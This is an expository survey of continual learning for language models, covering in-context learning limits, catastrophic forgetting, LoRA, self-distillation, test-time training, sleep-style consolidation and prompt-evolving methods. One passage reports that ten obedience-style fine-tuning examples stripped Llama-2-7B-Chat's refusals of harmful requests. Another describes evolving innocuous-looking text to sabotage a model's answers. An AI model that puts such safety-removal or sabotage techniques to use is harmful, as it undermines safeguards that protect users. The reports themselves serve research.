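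He thinks this because training can find only some programs. An ideal imitator that could search all possible computer programs would eventually find the Atari program itself, including its rule for changing its own weights. Training a transformer searches only the computations a transformer can do with its weights fixed, and selects whichever comes closest to imitating it. The frozen copy would have to simulate in its activations how another network changes as its weights are updated millions of times. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to carry them out, in code that updates weights.

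Byrnes applies this to people as well. A language model may imitate a man, Joe, as he is today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. Byrnes does not think it can imitate the process by which Joe learns the subject, at least not in a way that would extend to years spent building a new field. He leaves open whether developers could attach weight updates to a language model and get real continual learning that way.

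One commenter thought that the limit Byrnes blamed on imitation came from the transformer itself. Each layer can build only on the layers below it, so a network of *D* layers can take about *D* learning steps in one pass through the text, however long the text is. In the doubling example, a five-layer network that takes one step per layer would stop after five halvings. The limit on sequential steps is solid, but the exact number is less certain, because von Oswald and colleagues found that trained networks can make more progress with each step.

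But a model makes a new pass for every token it writes. It can write down a conclusion reached in its last layer, and its first layer can read it on the next pass. Another commenter argued that this removes the limit on sequence, and Byrnes accepts that a model with a notepad could in principle carry out any computation by following simple rules without understanding them. His claim is therefore a judgment about what is practical rather than a theorem, and he calls it a "rather strong belief".

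Byrnes's argument is also less sweeping than its title suggests. He says that someone who had read two billion lines of code could complete an eight-hour programming task without learning anything new, by recombining what they knew. If so, fixed weights do little to stop an agent from working alone for a day on a familiar kind of problem. He expects models with fixed weights to struggle in private codebases with many interacting quirks, and most of all with inventing new fields. Lampinen is less sure that they will struggle even with invention, since models have apparently reached new insights in mathematics despite learning new domains less efficiently than a mathematician.

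### Replies from in-context reinforcement learning

Some researchers have tried to build what Byrnes says cannot exist. In algorithm distillation, a method from 2022, developers train a transformer on records of other programs' learning so that it will learn in context as those programs did. Byrnes objects that the transformer may have only picked up the teacher's strategies. He compares this to watching a friend take twenty tries to beat a video game boss and then beating it in two, in which case he has learned how to beat the boss but not how to learn.

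He proposed a test in which the training records stop well before the teacher reaches its best play, to see whether the student still surpasses it. A commenter offered a paper on general-purpose in-context learning as a counterexample, citing a graph in which the student overtakes its teacher. Byrnes pointed out that the graph probably left out later records on which the student had trained, and the commenter agreed that they had misread it. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) describes a related attempt in which researchers trained a network to find its own method for learning tasks in sequence. They noted that it still needed to be scaled up.

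The best reply is *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, by Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026). They trained models on five games, including Minesweeper, Wordle and blackjack. Each model had three attempts at a game, kept the record of earlier attempts in its context, and earned a reward for every success. A failed first attempt could therefore raise the total reward if it uncovered useful information. They then froze the weights and tested the models on two games that were not in training, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, improved enough over its three attempts to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and larger versions of Qwen3 gained more than smaller ones.

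This shows that training can teach a model to learn better from its context, and that the skill carries over to unfamiliar games. But the model had only three attempts of at most ten moves each, far fewer than Byrnes's millions of steps. The researchers stopped at three because the context window held only about 32,000 tokens.

Without such training, models seem to improve when they can see their past attempts but make little use of the scores. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, proved that attention can favour earlier attempts that scored well, much as a basic reinforcement learning algorithm does, though the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested whether models do this by letting one retry programming problems and simulated science tasks with its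 past attempts and scores in the context. The model improved, but it did almost as well when they swapped high scores for low ones, and the improvement hardly changed when they replaced the scores with random numbers or deleted them.

A second experiment fixed the earlier attempts in advance and varied only the scores, across 360 pairings of six models with programming problems. The true scores made the difference in 14 of those pairings. Showing models past attempts also raised the share of their answers that repeated one of those attempts from 16% to 34%. So showing a model failed attempts may lead it to repeat them.

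These findings support Byrnes, but Kwon and colleagues used small and mid-range models and gave them raw records. An agent can instead turn its experience into written lessons first. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent that used written instructions solved 26 of 97 tasks on its first try and 48 on its fourth, while the same model's score without them barely changed. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026) applies the idea to robots. Its frozen model rehearses a task and revises its own text instructions until they stop improving.

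### A model from 1930

Byrnes uses a thought experiment to support his broader claim that real understanding has to be in the weights. Suppose a model is trained on data with all linear algebra removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context and asked hard questions that the books don't answer. He strongly predicts that the model would fail. Nearly every sentence in such a book links one unfamiliar idea to another, and the model has to make sense of them all within a single pass. On the next pass it starts again with the same weights. A student with the same books would slowly make progress, because her brain changes as she reads.

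A commenter replied that the model could write itself short explanations of new concepts and build on them. Byrnes answered that such explanations are just more textbook material, and that the books already contain good ones. The commenter suspected that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and doubted that automating AI research would require concepts as new as linear algebra once was.

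Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) have since run something close to the experiment Byrnes described. In *Introducing talkie*, they trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They gave such models a few example programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones, with a hundred tries per problem. The models did far worse than others of the same design trained on the web. They solved only problems whose solutions were one line long or a small edit to an example. In the best case, a model saw a function that encodes text by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Scores rose slowly as the models got larger.

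The writer Robin Sloan took this as a fairly clear answer. A clever person from the 1930s could learn Python without trouble, but when Sloan considered whether a model could, he concluded "no, it can't, not really" (*Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, 2026).

The test is too weak to settle that. According to *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, the model's download page, its context window is 2,048 tokens, which can hold a few pages but far less than a textbook. The model is also small by current standards, and scanning errors in old books and newspapers made its training less efficient. Some later facts also leaked into its training text, though that would tend to help it.

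Demis Hassabis has suggested a harder challenge, seeing whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes a recent attempt at this, called Machina Mirabilis. That tests discovery, but an agent on the job more often has to absorb what other people already know. A closer test of Byrnes's claim would start with a larger model trained on old text, give one copy modern textbooks in a long context window, train a second copy on the same books, and give both the same exam.

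## Laboratory methods for updating weights after release

A model trained on those textbooks might pass the exam but lose many of its earlier abilities. This is called catastrophic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen described it in neural networks in 1989, and it is still the main obstacle to updating a released model. Researchers therefore score each method on how well the model does on the new material and how well it keeps what it could already do. *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) calls these acquisition and retention.

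### Why a network forgets

Suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1, and outputs *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>. Task A is to output 2 when the inputs are (1, 1), which the network already does. Task B is to output 3 when the inputs are (1, 0), but the network at first outputs 1.

In task B the second input is zero, so *w*<sub>2</sub> has no effect on the error and training changes only *w*<sub>1</sub>, which rises from 1 to 3. The network now does task B correctly, but on task A it outputs 3 + 1 = 4.

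The weights 3 and −1 would solve both tasks. Training on B alone cannot find them, because nothing in B shows that *w*<sub>2</sub> needs to change, but alternating between A and B does. Developers already mix old and new material in this way, and researchers call it replay. The amount of training grows with the model's history, since each new task requires training again on everything that came before it.

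### How much language models forget

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues at Meta (2025) taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. With full fine-tuning, which lets training change every weight, the model's score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89%. The test was harsh because each training step used 64 paraphrases of a single fact, but an assistant that learned from one user's remarks would face similarly narrow material.

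A model may still hold some of the knowledge it seems to have forgotten. For *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), Zheng, Cai and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, an employer and four other facts. They trained a new model on texts about 100,000 of these people, then taught it to answer questions about them, and finally taught it about 20,000 people who had not appeared in its training. Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

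They then retrained the model briefly on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half, where it scored 96%. That training could not have taught it the facts in the second half, so it must have kept them and lost only the tendency to produce them when asked. Zheng and colleagues found the same with safety training. Ten examples that cast Llama-2-7B-Chat as an absolutely obedient agent cut its rate of resisting harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and training on ten refusals brought it back to about 99%.

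These repairs take little computation, but somebody has to notice the damage and have suitable examples. When no old data was available, the best remedy Zheng and colleagues found was freezing the network's bottom layers. This raised accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%, twice what any other technique achieved but less than half the model's original accuracy.

### Small added weights

The weights that low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds to a model take the form of thin matrices. For a frozen weight matrix *W* with *n* rows and *m* columns, the developer trains a pair of them, *B* with *n* rows and *r* columns, and *A* with *r* rows and *m* columns. When the model runs, it uses

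*W* + (*α*/*r*) *BA*

where *r* is the rank and *α* is a setting that controls how strongly the addition counts. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights, while a pair of rank 16 holds 131,072, less than 1% as many. Removing the pair restores the original model exactly.

A model updated with LoRA can still forget what it knew. In Lin and colleagues' test of 1,000 facts, LoRA lowered the model's score on general questions by 71%, only somewhat less than full fine-tuning did. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) cites earlier work showing that LoRA tends to keep more old knowledge than full fine-tuning but learn less, and that even this does not always hold. The paper's own method penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for old knowledge, which reduced forgetting when the new material was mathematics.

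A smaller, lower-rank addition does not reliably reduce forgetting. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) describes an experiment in which RoBERTa, an older language model, learned six tasks in sequence. When all versions reached similar accuracy on each new task, those with the lowest ranks forgot the most. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) reports the opposite for a simplified network learning a second task. Forgetting keeps growing with rank, while performance on the new task stops improving once the rank matches the task's complexity. The setups differ too much for one result to refute the other, so a developer would have to find a good rank by trial.

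Some researchers avoid forgetting by training a separate pair of low-rank matrices for each task, according to *An Empirical Analysis of Forgetting in Pre-trained Models with Incremental Low-Rank Updates* (2024). This suits a company with many customers, since each could have a private pair. But it only delays the problem, because each customer's pair would still have to learn something new every day.

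### Self-distillation

Ordinary fine-tuning makes a model copy text that somebody else wrote. Self-distillation has the model write its own answers and corrects those instead. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the same model in two roles:

1. The developer takes a task *x* and an expert's answer to it, *c*.
2. The student, which is the model with only the task in its context, writes an answer *y*.
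3. The teacher, which is the model with both the task and the expert's answer in its context, works out how likely it would have been to write each token of *y*.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

In its basic form, training minimises

*L*(*θ*) = E<sub>*y*</sub> [ log ( *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*y* | *x*) / *π*(*y* | *x*, *c*) ) ]

where *π*<sub>*θ*</sub> gives the student's probabilities, *π* gives the teacher's, and E<sub>*y*</sub> is the average over answers the student writes. The penalty is large when the student favours an answer that the teacher finds unlikely. In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got better results from a variant that measures the gap from the teacher's side, and they used a running average of the student's past weights as the teacher.

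The method uses in-context learning to produce the behaviour that the student model is trained to match. In a test of choosing the right software tool for a request, Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights, succeeded 42% of the time alone and every time when shown an expert's answer. The model that sees the answer serves as the teacher. Its behaviour also stayed much closer to the original model's than that of a model fine-tuned on the experts' answers, so training the student to match it was less likely to change unrelated behaviour.

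Shenfeld and colleagues then taught the 7-billion-weight model chemistry questions, tool use and clinical reasoning in turn. With ordinary fine-tuning, its score on each skill fell as soon as training on the next one began. With self-distillation, it kept all three skills. In a second test, the model learned about natural disasters of 2025 from Wikipedia articles totalling about 200,000 tokens, which were converted into a set of questions and answers about five times as long. After self-distillation, it answered 89% of questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning and 9% after training on the raw articles. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98%, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. These results were close to the 91% and 100% that a model scored when given the right article for each question.

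Training took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. Some older abilities still declined slightly, and the student sometimes began its answers with phrases such as "Based on the text", although it had no text. The advantage over ordinary fine-tuning increased with model size. On the chemistry questions, a model with 3 billion weights did worse than with ordinary fine-tuning, a 7-billion-weight model did four points better, and a 14-billion-weight model did seven points better. This is encouraging for larger models, but the method may have a ceiling, because a model would be a poor teacher of a new field if, as Byrnes predicts, it could not make sense of that field from a textbook in its context.

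### Sparse memory fine-tuning

The tiny network could also have a third weight, *w*<sub>3</sub>, which starts at 0 and whose input is 1 in task B and 0 in task A. Ordinary training on B would then raise *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>3</sub> by 1 each, and the output on A would rise from 2 to 3. If the developer froze *w*<sub>1</sub> and let only *w*<sub>3</sub> change, *w*<sub>3</sub> would rise to 2, and the network would do both tasks correctly. In their own method, Lin and colleagues look for weights like *w*<sub>3</sub> in a real model.

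They replaced part of one layer with a memory of a million slots, each holding a list of trainable numbers. For each token the model consults only a few dozen slots per attention-like lookup. Before training on a new fact, the software counts which slots the fact activates. It then compares these counts with 1,000 batches of ordinary text and gives slot *i* the score

(share of all slot uses that went to *i*) × log ( 1,001 / (ordinary batches that used *i* + 1) )

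A slot that every ordinary batch uses scores zero, because log 1 = 0, no matter how often the new fact activates it. Such a slot probably does general work like grammar. The software then updates only the 500 highest-scoring slots and leaves the rest of the model frozen.

In the test of 1,000 facts, the model's score on general questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after full fine-tuning and 71% after LoRA. It learned the new facts at least as well as with either of those methods. Lin and colleagues had similar success with 1,824 Wikipedia passages, updating 10,000 slots at a time. Part of the gain came from switching to a simpler training algorithm, which did not help the other two methods in the same way.

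Their model had the memory from the start of its training, so the method would not help a company that had already trained a model without it. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes how to add memory layers to an existing model. The extended model adapted quickly with little forgetting, while full fine-tuning taught the model little and badly lowered its scores on school mathematics problems. Both tests concerned facts, but an agent also needs to learn skills to get better at a job.

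### Reinforcement learning on recent work

Reinforcement learning can teach skills without an expert's answers, as long as software can check the result, for example by running a program's tests. For a released agent, the developer could take the practice tasks from the agent's recent work. In GRPO, a common version, the model makes a group of attempts at each task, and each attempt is weighted by how far its score is above or below the group's average. If one attempt in four passes, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Training therefore favours the success and discourages the failures.

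Training on scored attempts makes more use of the scores than models seem to when they only see scores in context, where Kwon and colleagues found that false scores helped almost as much as true ones. It also tends to cause less forgetting than training a model to copy example answers, because the model learns from its own output. However, it needs a group of attempts for each task, while self-distillation needs only one.

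Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, report how GRPO changed two open-weight models' scores on competition mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, a US contest, Qwen3-8B rose from 73.8% to 76.4% and Qwen3-1.7B from 49.8% to 51.0%. Qwen3-8B did not improve on the 2025 contest. These problems were exercises rather than records of an agent's work. Of the methods Behrouz and colleagues describe, the closest to learning from deployment is Online Experiential Learning, also from 2026, which extracts lessons from an agent's past interactions, trains them into the weights by self-distillation, and repeats the cycle.

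*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) studies agents that keep a record of their experience and can also update their weights after release. Its findings suggest that reinforcement learning can refine how an agent uses that record. If so, weight updates would make the record more useful rather than replace it.

### Training while reading

The methods so far separate work from training. Test-time training combines them. The model with a constant response time mentioned earlier comes from Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*. It reads a document in blocks of about 1,000 tokens. At each token it predicts the next one, and at the end of a block it takes one step of gradient descent on its errors:

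*W*<sub>*i*</sub> = *W*<sub>*i*−1</sub> − *η* × (average gradient over block *i*)

Only some weights in the last quarter of the network change. A second set of weights alongside them stays fixed to preserve what the model learned before release. The model's attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens, so the changing weights have to store any information from earlier tokens.

Training an ordinary model in this way helps very little, so Tandon and colleagues prepared the starting weights for it. During the original training, the model went through the whole procedure on each text, and the developer's software adjusted the starting weights to reduce the errors the model made along the way.

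The researchers tested models with up to 3 billion weights on books. At 128,000 tokens, the model using test-time training predicted text better than one with full attention and read 2.7 times faster. But it retained the gist of the text and lost details. When the researchers hid a password in 128,000 tokens of text, full attention found it 99% of the time and test-time training 6% of the time. Training the model was also 3.4 times slower at the short lengths that use most of a developer's computing power.

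The method needs no special data because the model learns from whatever it reads, but it keeps what it learns only until the end of the document. The method technically meets the definition of an update in use, but in Pacchiardi and colleagues' scheme it belongs to the first level, along with an ordinary context window.

### Nested Learning

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google (2025) want a model to retain what it learns in use. They describe an ordinary transformer as working at two speeds. Attention adapts to every token and then starts afresh, while the layers that store knowledge never change after training. They propose adding parts that update at speeds in between.

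The Hope network replaces each knowledge layer with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. For instance, one block might update every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000. Each block adds up the corrections from its own interval and applies them together. If new learning overwrites something in a fast block, a slower block may still hold it and can pass it back. Hope also generates part of its own learning rule as it processes input.

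*Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), Google's November announcement, describes the approach as a way to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. The experiments support only the claim of mitigation. The researchers converted Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights to the new design and trained them on a further 15 billion tokens. They then had models learn to translate from two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model that could manage either language alone fell back almost to its untaught level. Hope with three extra memory speeds nearly matched the ordinary model's results from learning one language at a time.

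Small versions of Hope trained from scratch, with 1.3 billion weights or fewer, beat transformers of the same size on language modelling and common-sense reasoning, but transformers did better on all six tests of recalling facts from a text. Learning two languages in sequence is also a short test for a system meant to keep learning throughout its life.

### Sleep

A slow block eventually has to update too, and it can then lose knowledge it had preserved. The sleep framework, from the same Google group, addresses this by adding room for new knowledge. A Google Research blog post, *The sleep framework*, introduced it to a general audience in October 2026, but an early version of the paper had been public since September 2025.

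While awake, the model takes in text and its fast blocks change. When a fast block is due to overwrite itself, the model stops taking input and goes through the first phase of sleep, memory consolidation:

1. The software works out the fast block's new weights but does not yet apply them.
2. It makes a student copy that has the new weights and a small added set of weights, like a LoRA pair, in the next slower block. The current model, which still has its memories, acts as the teacher.
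3. The teacher and the student both generate text, and training brings the student's predictions closer to the teacher's. Only the added weights change.
4. The student also sees the beginnings of texts that the teacher wrote and earns a reward for continuing them with similar meaning and wording.
5. The software applies the delayed update, switches on the added weights, and clears the temporary ones in the fast block for reuse.

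The model rehearses text that it generates while it still retains the original experience, rather than replaying the experience itself, and the result is compressed into a small new part of the network. In the second phase, which Behrouz and colleagues call dreaming, the model writes practice texts about recent material, with some unrelated knowledge mixed in at random by the software. The software keeps the texts likely to change the model most, plus a few random ones, trains a separate copy of the model on each, and rewards the model for texts that improved their copy. This phase extends SEAL, an earlier method by Zweiger and colleagues.

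On questions about a passage the model could no longer see, accuracy was 31.9% with no training on the passage and 48.9% after sleep. When the model had to absorb 200 passages together, accuracy after sleep was 46.2%, so it still answered fewer than half of the questions correctly in both tests. SEAL alone scored 46.7% and 43.2% on the same tests. Without dreaming, the system scored only 35.7% and 36.2%, so most of the improvement came from dreaming, the part of the system that had a predecessor.

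On the 2024 AIME, consolidation alone raised Qwen3-8B from 73.8% to 79.2%, about twice the gain from GRPO, but on the 2025 contest it added less than a point. Leaving out the extra weights, the main novelty, lowered the score by one point on each contest. On visual puzzles, a model with 1 billion weights succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 72.5% for SEAL, but the test had eight puzzles left after the researchers removed those the standard setups could not solve. In the translation test, more rounds of consolidation reduced forgetting.

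Behrouz and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that plain self-distillation can run indefinitely. They cite work by Kim and colleagues that found it made models up to 40% worse on unfamiliar mathematics, and reports of training collapsing after many repetitions. They expect sleep to hold up better because it stores new knowledge in fresh weights first. Their experiments are too short to show that sleep would hold up over months of daily use, and the network grows a little each time it sleeps.

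### How close this is to a product

The largest model in any of these tests had 14 billion weights, about as few as the model trained on pre-1931 text. Size may be the lesser problem, since self-distillation worked better in larger models and LoRA already works in commercial services. Test-time training and Nested Learning would be harder for a company to adopt, because it would have to build them into its next model or convert an existing one by training it on billions more tokens.

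A more serious gap is that the tests are short. At the earlier estimate of 30,000 tokens of experience a day, the 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia are about a week's work, and many new employees learn more than three skills in their first month. Patel's imagined editor would need some 180 daily updates to reach six months. O'Neill reported that models trained on examples start to lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates, which is about as many as the editor would need.

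The training material was also unusually clean. Shenfeld and colleagues used expert answers, and Lin and colleagues used facts they knew to be true. An agent's own record contains mistakes, dead ends and instructions that applied only once, so a person or program has to choose which parts the model should retain. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from noisy examples and user conversations to future work. Reinforcement learning handles mistakes better, but only where software can check whether an attempt succeeded.

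A company could therefore already update a strong model in a modest way after release, by training small added weights for each customer every night or week, using self-distillation to limit damage to its other abilities, and testing the result before deploying it. Cursor goes further for one product by training on many users' pooled work. Nobody has published a demonstration of a leading model that learns unattended from its own work for months and keeps its other abilities. Companies may be ahead of what they publish, and Amodei's forecast of a solution within a year or two suggests that Anthropic expects to be. For now, a ban on updating weights in use would rule out a useful way of tailoring a model to one customer. It would also rule out a much more powerful ability that these experiments make plausible but have not demonstrated.

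## Experiments comparing notes, long context and weight updates

How much a ban on weight updates would hold an agent back depends on how well it can learn without them. Patel and Mowshowitz argued about this without testing it. Since 2025, several teams have run experiments on tasks other than the ones in that debate, and a few have directly compared notes with weight updates.

### Automatic prompt improvement

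Developers can already teach an agent a good deal through text. They can give it standing instructions and write skill files, each covering one kind of job, which the agent opens only when that job comes up. They can also use retrieval, in which software searches stored documents or past work for the passages closest to the current task and copies them into the context window.

Somebody has to write those instructions well, and Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automated that work. Their program improves a prompt by trial and error:

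1. It starts with a pool containing one simple prompt, and scores that prompt on a set of validation problems.
2. It picks a prompt from the pool. Only prompts that hold the best score on at least one problem are eligible, and those that lead on more problems have a better chance.
3. It runs the model with that prompt on a few training tasks and keeps the full record, including the reasoning, the scores and any error messages.
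4. A language model reads the record, works out which instructions caused the successes and failures, and writes a revised prompt.
5. The program tries the revised prompt on the same few tasks. If the average score rises, the prompt joins the pool and goes through the validation problems.
6. When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the best average.

One prompt for a system that answers questions by searching twice began as a single line. The final version told the model to search for whatever the first search had missed. For example, if the first document gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

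Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, on six tasks. With Qwen3-8B, GEPA raised the average score from 45.2% to 54.9%, and GRPO raised it to 48.9%. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, about six times as many as GEPA on average. GEPA has an advantage here because it learns from error messages, while GRPO uses only the score. GRPO scored higher on one task, competition mathematics, by 38% to 32%, or about two problems in 30.

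Prompts also have the advantage over weight updates that a developer can move prompts to a different model. Prompts that GEPA evolved for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by nine points with no further work. LoRA weights fit only the model they were trained on, so a company would have to retrain them for every new release.

GEPA also beat retrieval in a small test in which GPT-4o wrote code for a new type of AMD chip. The code used 4% of the chip's capacity when the model worked on its own, and 16% when it was given passages retrieved from the technical manuals. With a single prompt evolved by GEPA and no retrieval at run time, the figure was 27%, although GEPA had used the manuals while writing the prompt. Agrawal and colleagues call these results early.

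### A playbook that grows

GEPA tends to produce short prompts, and its developers found that better prompts were usually shorter. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue instead that models do best with long, detailed notes and can pick out what matters for themselves. They were responding to a failure they call context collapse, which they saw in an agent whose model rewrote all its notes after each task on AppWorld, a benchmark of chores in simulated everyday apps. After 60 rewrites, the notes ran to 18,282 tokens and the agent scored 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and the score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes.

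Their system, ACE, never rewrites the whole text. It keeps a playbook of separate entries and divides the work among three roles, all of which the same model can play:

1. The Generator attempts a task with the playbook in its context, and marks which entries helped and which misled it.
2. The Reflector studies the attempt and its outcome and draws lessons from them.
3. The Curator turns the lessons into short entries, each with an identifier and a count of how often it has helped or harmed.
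4. Ordinary software, with no language model involved, adds the entries to the playbook and removes near-duplicates.

ACE raised the average score of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld from 42.4% to 56.1% as the model worked through the test, or to 59.5% if it had first practised on training tasks. The model received no correct answers and learned instead from signals such as whether its code ran.

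The method depends on those signals. On a financial task with 139 possible labels, the model scored 70.7% without a playbook. With one, it scored 76.7% when it saw the right answer after each attempt, but 67.3% when it did not, because the playbook filled up with wrong lessons. Agrawal and colleagues showed how much damage bad text can do by running GEPA in reverse, to find harmless-looking additions that would lower a model's score. Remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition problems from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in. Agrawal and colleagues chose these remarks because they were harmful, and ordinary irrelevant text would do much less damage.

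A growing playbook also takes up the context window. Zhang and colleagues reply that providers store the parts of a prompt that do not change, and in their test this cut input costs by 83%. But the pruning may work less well than they describe. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reports that the published version of ACE only adds entries, so the playbook can grow quickly, and the researchers had to cap it at 100 entries in their tests.

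### Compressed context

Retrieval and playbooks both use tokens on every task. *Cartridges* (2025) instead compresses a set of documents into a small, reusable piece of the model's working memory. The model first writes questions and answers about the documents. Some questions test a detail such as a date or a name, and others require combining a fact from the documents with one from outside them. Training then adjusts a short block of stored keys and values, which the model would normally compute from its context, until the block can replace the documents. The block goes in front of each new input.

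Gradient descent on recent experience has produced a lasting change in the model's behaviour without changing its weights. A rule that forbade only weight updates would allow this, although it is closer to training than to taking notes.

### Reading a fact and training on it

Models use a fact very flexibly while it is in their context, which sets a high standard for compression and weight updates. In Shenfeld and colleagues' test on the disasters of 2025, a model with the right article in its context did much better on indirect questions than one given ordinary fine-tuning.

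A model can usually use the implications of a statement it reads in context, but may not be able to if it was trained on the statement instead. Self-distillation closed most of that gap, and the questions in *Cartridges* that combine inside and outside facts serve a similar purpose. Facts that fit in the context window are therefore better kept there than in the weights, and a company would move them into the weights mainly to save space.

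### Eight methods under one protocol

The broadest comparison is *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), by researchers at UC Berkeley and the investment firm Capital Fund Management, among others. They define continual learning as becoming more competent as the world changes. They distinguish change in "space", where the model meets new domains, from change in "time", where the task stays the same but the facts behind it change, suddenly or slowly, or the agent's own actions alter its surroundings.

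Every method started from the same model, Qwen3-8B, and went through *K* stages in a fixed order. After each stage, the method could make any changes.

| Method | What changes between stages | How it learns |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | The prompt | Rewriting after a review of attempts |
| ACE | The playbook | Adding, keeping or dropping entries |
| SFT | All weights | Ordinary fine-tuning |
| SDFT | All weights | Self-distillation, with the previous stage's model as teacher |
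| GRPO | All weights | Reinforcement learning on scored attempts |
| SDPO | All weights | Favouring the model's higher-scored answers over its lower-scored ones |
| Cartridges | A stored block of 2,048 tokens' worth | Distilling questions and answers about the material |
| In-place TTT | Some weights, reset after each input | Adjusting while reading |

After every stage the researchers tested the model on all the stages. If *R*<sub>i,j</sub> is the accuracy on stage *j* after training on stage *i*, and *R*<sub>0,j</sub> is the accuracy before any training, then

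backward transfer = (1/(*K*−1)) Σ<sub>k=1…K−1</sub> (*R*<sub>K,k</sub> − *R*<sub>k,k</sub>)

forward transfer = (1/(*K*−1)) Σ<sub>k=2…K</sub> (*R*<sub>k−1,k</sub> − *R*<sub>0,k</sub>)

Backward transfer is negative when later stages damage earlier skills. If a model scores 60% on finance just after learning it and 40% at the end, the drop adds −20 points to the sum. Forward transfer is positive when earlier stages help with a stage the model has not reached yet.

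The model learned three new domains in order, first using software tools, then answering questions about finance, then biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA improved the finance score by almost 40 points, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. ACE was slightly steadier but had the same problem. SDFT was the only method that ended at or above its starting score on all three. Cartridges and In-place TTT stayed flat or declined, even though the researchers let them review material from earlier stages.

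GEPA's losses reflect how it updates prompts more than the limits of prompts in general. According to *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026), the usual rule accepts a rewritten prompt if it does better on the current task, without checking earlier tasks, so instructions that supported an old skill can disappear. An agent that kept a separate skill file for finance would have no reason to overwrite it while learning biology. It would need to open the right file, which is easy when the tasks are this different and harder when they are similar.

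**Changed facts.** For the second test, the researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 to find facts that had changed. They also tested unchanged facts to see whether learning the new ones did any harm. On a scale from 0 to 1, GEPA had the best score on changed facts, 0.24 in the last month, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO improved less on changed facts, but not at the expense of unchanged ones. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

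That last result did not hold in a cleaner version of the test. Many of the Wikipedia edits had only changed formatting, and when the researchers filtered these out and gave partial credit for near misses, SDFT neither learned the new facts nor harmed the old ones. Only GRPO and SDPO improved, from a baseline of 0.17 to about 0.22, which is equivalent to two or three of the 50 changed facts in each month's test.

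The way the researchers adapted SDFT also partly explains why it tends to leave old beliefs in place. Their teacher is the model from the previous stage, which holds the outdated belief. Shenfeld and colleagues' teacher had the new answer in its context, and their students learned new facts well.

None of the eight methods could look anything up. An agent with a search tool would read the current Wikipedia article, which seems a better way to handle changed facts than any of the eight.

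**Slow drift.** The third test asked the model to read a company's annual report and predict whether its share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The model went through the filings for 2015 to 2020 year by year. Each filing gives very little information about the share price, so a learner has to combine weak evidence from thousands of pages while ignoring patterns that held for only a year or two.

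The untrained model was right about half the time. SDFT's accuracy on years it had not yet seen rose to about 62%, and Cartridges stayed between 55% and 58% on both past and future years. GRPO got worse because the outcomes were so noisy that it often rewarded the wrong answer. ACE fitted past years somewhat better but failed on later ones. GEPA filled its prompt with generic advice about financial analysis. The test sets had only 50 filings a year, so SDFT's lead amounts to a handful of companies, but it is the clearest case of a weight update capturing something that the notes did not.

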